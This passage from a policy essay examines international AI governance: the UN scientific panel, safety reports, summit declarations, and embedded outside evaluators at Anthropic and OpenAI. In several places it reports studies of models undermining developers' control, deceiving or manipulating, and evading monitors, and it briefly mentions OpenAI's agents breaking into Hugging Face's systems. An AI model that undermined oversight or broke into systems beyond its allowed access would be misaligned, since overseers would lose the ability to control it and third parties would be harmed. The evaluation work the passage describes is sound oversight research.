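Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. Its reason is unclear. Officials may have disliked the content, or the administration may have been avoiding joint international work in general, since it had left the World Health Organization the month before.

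Backing the report commits a government to less than endorsing a declaration does, because the government nominates an adviser and does not adopt the findings. The report lost little expertise when the US government withdrew, since researchers from Stanford, Princeton and MIT still helped write it and American developers still reviewed it. The US government may have lost more, if none of its officials now has the job of reading the drafts.

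### How the UN chose its 40 experts

The General Assembly created the UN Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to help guide the Panel and have more say over nominations. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Keeping large technology companies at a distance was much less controversial.

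The consensus did not extend to the choice of members. Secretary-General António Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026, as Global Issues' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026) reported. The Assembly approved it the following week by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China, Russia and European countries voted in favour. That leaves 72 of the 193 members that did not vote.

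In a single month, the US government declined to back the safety report, voted against the Panel and endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. This fits the earlier explanation of why it signed the declaration, which was that Washington accepted a text about spreading AI but not international bodies that assess the risks.

American scientists are included despite the American vote. The members come from 37 countries, according to Mila, with two each from the United States, China and Germany, and all serve in a personal capacity. At least five, including Bengio, had also worked on the International AI Safety Report as writers or advisers, so agreement between the two reports does not amount to two independent confirmations.

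### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first report on 1 July, five days before the UN Dialogue opened. It concludes that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure them. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and the institutions that could do so independently are "embryonic".

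The Panel also thinks that evaluators often test the wrong thing, and that they should examine the whole system in use, including its tools, surroundings and users, as well as the model. An agent that behaves well alone may still cause trouble when it interacts with other agents, and tests of single agents cannot detect that. The resolution that created the Panel forbids it to cover military AI, so it offers no advice on questions such as human involvement in military decisions, which Trump and Xi discussed in Shenzhen.

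Bengio and Ressa chose to make no policy recommendations. Tanner and colleagues report that the two argued recommendations would politicise the Panel's job of providing evidence. The worry is reasonable, since a government that dislikes a proposal has a motive to attack the findings behind it. But it is hard to provide evidence without seeming to recommend something. The Panel describes the AI summits and the Network as partial and ad hoc, calls for more sustained processes, and names a UN-based platform as "one promising option". A diplomat could easily read that as a recommendation that favours the organisation to which the Panel belongs.

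### Is the Panel independent?

A week after the Panel published its report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel had not explained how it protects itself from governments or industry. They work at Umeå University in Sweden, and Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, so they are not opponents of the idea.

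They point out that states appointed the members and that the Panel's reporting schedule follows the UN's political calendar. They compare it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and find it unclear whether states can filter the AI Panel's work in a similar way. The AI Panel states in its report that it had full discretion over the content, which partly answers the question.

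Their complaint about funding is harder to dismiss. The Panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and it has published no declarations of its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that these omissions are not evidence of capture. The European Medicines Agency publishes declarations of interests in a searchable database, so the Panel could follow an existing procedure.

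They also object to how the Panel handles evidence and disagreement. Its mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists, but its report presents a "broad consensus" with the caveat that no member is expected to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell which points members disputed. The Panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, yet it relies on benchmark scores that developers produced. It also gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk more space than the everyday harms of existing systems, without explaining how it ranked them. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the Panel obscures human responsibility for AI, but finds sensible its point that decisions about design and deployment are the main drivers of harm.

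Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish its methods, records of its deliberations, and its members' competing views. They also propose a standing committee on conflicts of interest and pooled funding that no single donor controls. They want the Panel clearly separated from the UN office that houses the secretariat, because that office has its own policy aims.

The UN has apparently conceded part of the point about interests. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported this on 25 September, after an investigation into links between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Four days earlier, the Panel had published its brief on the OpenAI incident, concluding that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. This criticism suggests that the Panel was not protecting OpenAI, but it does not settle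 the matter, because a donor can influence which risks a panel studies without softening what it writes about a company.

### Did the reports change what states agreed?

Both full editions of the safety report came out late in the drafting of the summit declarations. The first appeared in January 2025, and EU officials were already discussing the French draft on 14 January. The second came out about a week before the nearly final New Delhi text. Governments with an adviser could have learned of the findings earlier from drafts of the report, but little in the declarations suggests that they used them.

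Ministers from the host governments had praised the report in forewords. In the 2025 foreword, Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, and Peter Kyle, her British counterpart, wrote that it laid the foundation for important discussions in Paris. That edition has sections on biological and chemical attacks and on loss of control, but the Paris statement mentions neither.

The contrast was sharper in New Delhi. In his foreword, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, pointed readers to model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises a specific safeguard if a model reaches a certain capability. Less than three weeks later, his government published a declaration that contained no thresholds or if-then commitments. On evaluation, it covered only shared tools and benchmarks. Bengio had not expected huge announcements there, according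 to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

Seoul's summit text is the most likely to have been influenced by an expert report. Bengio's team presented the interim report there, and the ministers wrote in some detail about weapons and about models that evade oversight. But the countries at Bletchley Park had named misuse and loss of control before anyone had written a report, so the same concerns may have produced both the interim report and the ministers' text. No summit has taken place since the UN Panel's first report, so the Panel's effect on a declaration is still unknown.

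The reports have had a clearer influence on law. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that Chinese AI law uses the safety report's three categories of risk: misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. California's rules on reporting AI incidents also draw on the safety report and on one that the state commissioned. Long technical documents may be more useful to legislators than to summit negotiators because legislators can spend months on a bill, while negotiators have a few weeks and a draft that somebody else wrote.

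### What a report can do that a delegate cannot

Governments that have no testers to send to a summit can still read an expert report. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers the executive summary of its *Preliminary Report* in the six official UN languages. A delegate from a small state can use it to check a claim by a larger one. But a summary does not give a ministry the staff to act on it, so Guterres was too hopeful when he said, as Euronews reported, that the Panel would let countries "engage on an equal footing" whatever their technical capacity.

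Reports are also harder to remove from a summit than people. The Trump administration cancelled its testers' trips to Paris at short notice, but it could not withdraw a report that had already come out in January. Report writers also do not have to defend a government's position, whereas a tester in a delegation does, at least in public.

But negotiators cannot ask a report about wording proposed after it was written. Suppose that, on the last night of negotiations, a delegation proposes that developers "establish the safety of their models by testing before release". A diplomat who had read the 2026 edition might remember the evaluation gap and object that tests cannot establish this. She would then need other wording, and would have to know whether "assess" would be enough, whether and for how long developers should keep testing after release, and whether a small company could afford it.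 A tester down the corridor could give her rough answers in minutes.

Testers may also know things that can't go in a public report. Bengio's team works from published evidence, while staff at the UK institute or the US centre have tested models before release. Where their agreements with developers allow it, these staff could warn their own negotiators that a risk is no longer hypothetical.

Governments could fairly easily have both the report and experts in the room. Each of the 29 countries behind the 2026 edition has nominated an adviser to comment on the draft and could add that person to its delegation. Not all of these advisers are testers, but they should know where the evidence is strong and whom to call. The United States no longer has such an adviser.

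### Linking the Panel to the Dialogue in May 2027

The UN links its scientists to its diplomats more formally than the summit series does. The Panel must present its findings at every Dialogue, and the second takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The new co-chairs have a harder task than their predecessors because they must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI, in time for a UN review in September 2027.

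The Center on International Cooperation proposes that the co-chairs use the Panel's work to guide those consultations and structure the Dialogue. This would be a change from 2026, when the report came out after six months of consultations and only days before the meeting. The Panel's next annual report is due to inform the May session, but if it again appears in the final week, the themes will already be fixed. The Panel also plans shorter briefs, on subjects such as child safety and whether existing governance instruments work, which could reach the co-chairs earlier.

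An older proposal would give governments a way to respond in writing. Before the UN had settled the Panel's design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that working groups publish twice a year, that the annual report coincide with the Dialogue, and that a separate advisory council review the report and add footnotes. Footnotes would let governments record objections without changing the scientists' text, but they would also let any government distance itself from findings it disliked. Tucker and colleagues would probably want to know who sat on the council.

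The Panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue has only this one further session, so governments have limited time to establish a working link between them. The Panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states. The co-chairs could send it specific questions during the consultations, months before anyone has to settle the wording.

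## What the absence of evaluators implies for their role

Negotiators can learn from an expert report much of what a tester would have told them, but the report does little for the testers' own institution. There are serious arguments that absence from a summit weakens an evaluation body, protects it, or hardly affects it, but each argument depends on at least one premise that fits the record badly.

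### Absence weakens evaluation bodies

People who worry about missing testers could put their case in three premises:

1. Summits give evaluation bodies their mandates.
2. When testers take no part in the drafting, the text contains little that anyone could measure.
3. A body without a mandate loses access to models and, eventually, money.

If all three are true, a government harms its testers by not bringing them to a summit, even if the damage takes a year or two to appear.

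National governments and legislators decide what an institute may do, and they can change that decision without consulting a summit. Velasco and colleagues count the founding of national institutes, including the British and American ones, among the summits' early achievements, which gives the summits a little too much credit. Britain set up its taskforce months before the Bletchley Park summit, and the EU's AI Office gets its powers from EU legislation. India and China announced their bodies around the time of the Paris summit, but that summit's statement doesn't mention any such bodies. The summits did give ministers a deadline for announcements, and the Seoul summit led to the Network.

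One good example supports the premise about drafting. The Seoul ministers planned risk thresholds and testing guidelines soon after several governments had founded AI safety institutes. But nobody has published who wrote the passages on those plans, and ministers who cared about testing may have both founded the institutes and asked for the passages.

Paris is a poor example of what happens without testers, though it is the one usually given. The White House left the American testers out, and the statement contains nothing on testing. Both facts are well supported, but the first did not cause the second. The French draft of 30 January was already almost identical to the final statement, so testers arriving ten days later could have changed very little. They also worked for a government that refused to sign. To affect the wording, they would have had to comment in January, during a change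 of administration, on a text whose French drafters had chosen other subjects.

The third premise, that an institute loses access when a declaration doesn't mention it, has the weakest support. Two declarations in a row have left out evaluation bodies, so some sign of lost access should have appeared by now. Instead, the US centre has added agreements with three developers in that time. The UK institute is still the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stan (2026) in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

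A defender of the argument can point to what happened to the British institute in September 2026. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior American official justified the request by saying that the developers were American companies. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, which raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

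The administration reversed its request in October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) described the change as a softer stance on international safety efforts. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had reportedly lobbied for the reversal. He credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles, which was not part of the summit series, with bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

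The institute lost its access because of a political decision, and politicians restored it. No declaration played a part, which counts against the original argument. But the episode supports a narrower claim, that an evaluation body with only voluntary access needs politicians who will argue for it abroad. A summit is a convenient place to do that, though the person who has to be there is probably the minister rather than the tester.

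### Absence protects them

The opposite argument is that evaluators should stay away from negotiations because their findings are useful only if other people believe them. A delegate speaks for a government and defends its position. If an evaluator also serves as a delegate, listeners cannot easily tell a test result from a negotiating position, and they may discount later results too.

Suppose an American tester had told other delegations in Paris that a new model posed little danger, in the same week that Vice President Vance was warning against regulation. Even if the result was sound, other governments would have had reason to doubt it, and to be wary of the next report from the tester's institute. The chairs of the UN Panel had a similar worry when they decided to make no policy recommendations.

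One objection is that government testers have little neutrality to lose. The UK institute belongs to a ministry, and its current director, Henry de Zoete, led the British government's work on the Bletchley Park summit. The American standards agency lists promoting American values among its reasons for taking part in the Network. When the White House wanted to keep models from the UK institute, it cited the nationality of the developers, not the quality or fairness of British testing. It treated the institute as part of a foreign government, and would presumably have done so whether or not the institute's staff had attended the Paris summit.

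This objection goes a little too far, because working for a government is different from arguing for its position in public. Thurnherr distinguishes estimating a risk from deciding how much of it to accept. She thinks agreement on how likely a harmful event is should come from discussing the evidence, but that each country may reasonably want to set its own thresholds. A tester could tell negotiators how often a model completed an attack on a practice network, and leave the minister to decide whether that is too often.

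That reply preserves the concern about credibility, but it doesn't justify keeping testers at home. It supports a rule that testers in a delegation should advise in private, answer questions of fact and leave the speeches to others. The rule would sometimes be hard to keep, because a minister who is losing an argument will want the expert to say that the government's preferred threshold is the scientific one.

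The Paris summit provides no evidence that staying away protected any tester's reputation. The American testers had planned to go, so someone at their institute apparently thought the trip worthwhile. Foreign colleagues who hear that a government has kept its testers at home are unlikely to conclude that the testers are independent of it. The Network presented its language tests in Paris as the summit was ending, without any reported loss of trust. It is plausible that joining a delegation damages a tester's reputation, but this idea rests more on analogy with other professions than on any known case in AI.

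### Authority comes from access and law

A third view is that summits matter less than either argument implies. Developers and governments listen to an evaluator who has seen something they have not, or who can compel a company to act. An evaluation body gains neither access nor legal power by attending a summit, so it loses very little by missing one.

This view became more persuasive in the second half of 2026. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees. On 15 October the company announced that a team from the nonprofit METR had begun. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders examine the material and publish their conclusions.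 *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Redaction mattered within three weeks, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

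The House of Commons business committee then asked for the full report, but Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused. According to White's summary, Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the speed-up comes from using AI in research. Anthropic broadly agrees. But White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but does not prevent the company from showing it to a committee in confidence.

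An earlier exercise had gone more smoothly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. The companies provided their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. Except where the report notes otherwise, they redacted nothing important to the conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference, since evidence about how quickly a company is improving its models is more useful to a competitor than evidence about whether those models misbehave.

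OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common terms, including disclosure of conflicts of interest, a dispute procedure and periods in which the company can ask for publication to be delayed. The assignments are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of them, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's terms for the others.

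| Evaluator at OpenAI | Size or length | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it |
| METR | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward); the systems that monitor models |
| Transluce | Six weeks on site | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation |
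| Goodfire | No length announced | The internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

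In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees, although he praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained in early December that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called that a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that other researchers feared the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

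#### What the EU can require

The EU's AI Office does not depend on invitations. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied to developers since August 2025, but the power to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. Gao Ya, of the Chinese business outlet Yicai, sets out the main powers in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (2026). The office can:

- demand documents and information from a developer;
- evaluate a model and, where necessary, require access to it;
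- order the developer to correct a problem, or to take the model off the market;
- impose fines.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission has also opened complaint channels for the public and for companies that build on a model, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

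The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That is a modest start, and the office is small for the job. Its evaluation unit, which is responsible for every general-purpose model on the European market, had 36 staff that summer, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office's legal powers are also of limited use if it does not know when to use them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

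#### Access that companies can withdraw

Amodei compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, while a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that some of them have close social ties to staff at AI companies, which METR acknowledges. An accountant with such ties to a client would generally have to step aside.

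Defenders of the arrangement could reply that ending it would be embarrassing. Amodei made his promise in public, and Anthropic and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Apollo's complaint shows how publicity might work, since less than three weeks after the pilot was announced, outsiders knew that the two sides disagreed about its scope. But the publicity did not immediately get Apollo the access it wanted, and a company facing a serious commercial threat may well accept some bad press.

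Law is a better answer to this objection, but the EU is the only member of the Network with powers of this kind, and they may conflict with American policy. Earlier in 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting that Stan cites, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. If the US did this again and the EU demanded access to the model, the developer would have to disobey one of them or keep the model out of Europe, and nobody has yet tested which it would choose.

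#### States with no evaluation body

The third argument is also weak because it applies only to the few governments that have evaluators. The Network covers nine countries and the EU. If we count every EU member as covered by the AI Office and add India and China, the total is 37 states. Some others may have small evaluation bodies, but the UN has 193 members, so most governments have neither access to unreleased models nor a law that could compel it.

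These governments can still benefit from other people's tests. If the AI Office makes a developer fix a model, customers in Ghana may get the corrected version too. But Ghanaian officials do not decide which dangers the office looks for or which languages it tests, and they may never learn what it found. At a summit, they could at least ask about the tests. The absence of American testers from Paris may therefore have been a greater loss for other countries' delegates than for the US centre, which went on testing.

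Summits also have some influence on both access and law. Velasco and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on company commitments from earlier summits. The Bletchley Park plan for testing before release gave the UK institute a public promise to cite, even though several developers were slow to keep it. Because this influence is slow and indirect, an institute can miss one summit without much harm, but missing all of them might do more damage.

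The third argument's account of what makes an evaluation body effective still fits the record best. The British institute lost access because of the American government's request, and Anthropic's redactions kept evidence from METR's readers. A larger role at the Paris or New Delhi summit would not have helped in either case.

### Four ways to bring evaluators closer

Velasco and colleagues recommend regular links between the summits and the Network, such as coordinating meeting dates and sharing information. Governments have already tried a loose version of this in Paris and New Delhi, but meeting in the same city is not enough if the text is already finished.

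To be useful, a link would need to fit the drafting schedule. EU officials took up the texts for the last two summits 27 and 34 days before the summits. On the same schedule, work on the Geneva text would reach Brussels between 18 and 25 May 2027. The Swiss will have started earlier, so comments from the Network would be most useful by April. One suitable subject is the definition of an AI incident, including how much damage counts and what it means for an AI system to have caused it. Thurnherr lists this definition among the subjects that institutes can discuss at low risk. China's absence from the Network remains a problem, but Switzerland could ask Chinese evaluators for comments separately.

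The same memo proposes meetings between summits, where ministers and technical staff would discuss new findings, check progress on earlier promises and prepare the next summit. Such a meeting in autumn 2024 would have obliged somebody to explain how work on the Seoul ministers' risk thresholds was going. The drawback is the time these meetings would take. The UN Dialogue ends on 4 May 2027, less than seven weeks before the Geneva summit, and small institutes cannot send their best testers to every meeting without testing fewer models. Governments could save some travel by adding a ministers' session to the Network's own meetings, though ministers may be reluctant to travel to wherever a machine-learning conference is being held.

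Evaluators could also attend as observers, as companies might under the two-track proposal. That would answer the worry about credibility, because observers do not speak for a delegation. However, access to the plenary session alone would achieve almost nothing. Observers would also need to see the drafts and be allowed to comment in writing. Governments may resist this because leaks have embarrassed hosts before.

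The option most independent of governments is to invite organisations such as METR and Apollo. A government can keep its own testers at home, but not a nonprofit's staff. The weakness of these organisations is that they depend on companies. An Apollo researcher in Geneva, for example, could discuss an unreleased OpenAI model only as far as the agreement with OpenAI allowed. The host could at least require invited evaluators to declare their funding and personal ties.

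Even so, these organisations could help without revealing anything confidential. If a draft asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access", people who have just negotiated such access could explain what the phrase leaves open: which models and stages of training the evaluators may examine, who decides on redactions, how long a company may delay a report, and whether the evaluators may publicly describe the limits on their access. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, has pointed out that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, so a draft might cover those too.

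Of these remedies, written advice before the drafting ends seems to achieve the most for the effort. It takes little time, does not require testers to speak for anyone, and works for both institutes and nonprofits. Britain is about to try something similar at the G20. In a written answer of 3 December, a Foreign Office minister said the UK institute would publish details of new international technical standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). The government has also promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when it holds the G20 presidency. If the leaders' text uses any of the institute's wording, that will be better evidence of influence than the names on a delegation list.

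### What to expect in Geneva

If absence weakens evaluation bodies, a Geneva declaration drafted without them should contain no method, threshold or date for testing, like the New Delhi declaration. Over the following year or two, the bodies left out should also have more trouble getting access to models or funding than those that took part. A vague declaration alone would be weak evidence, because a host uninterested in testing would produce one even if evaluators took part.

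If staying away from summits protects evaluators, those who attend should be worse off for it. Developers or foreign institutes should become less willing to share results with institutes whose staff join delegations, while institutes that stay away should see no change. Testers who only advise in private should be harmed less than those who speak in public.

If authority comes from access and law, the list of delegates in Geneva should be almost useless for predicting which institutes are effective a year later. The British institute's access would still depend on American developers and the White House, METR's on its agreements with companies, and the AI Office's would depend on whether it uses its powers and can hire enough people to do so. Delegates from countries without evaluators would still notice whether anyone in Geneva could answer their questions.
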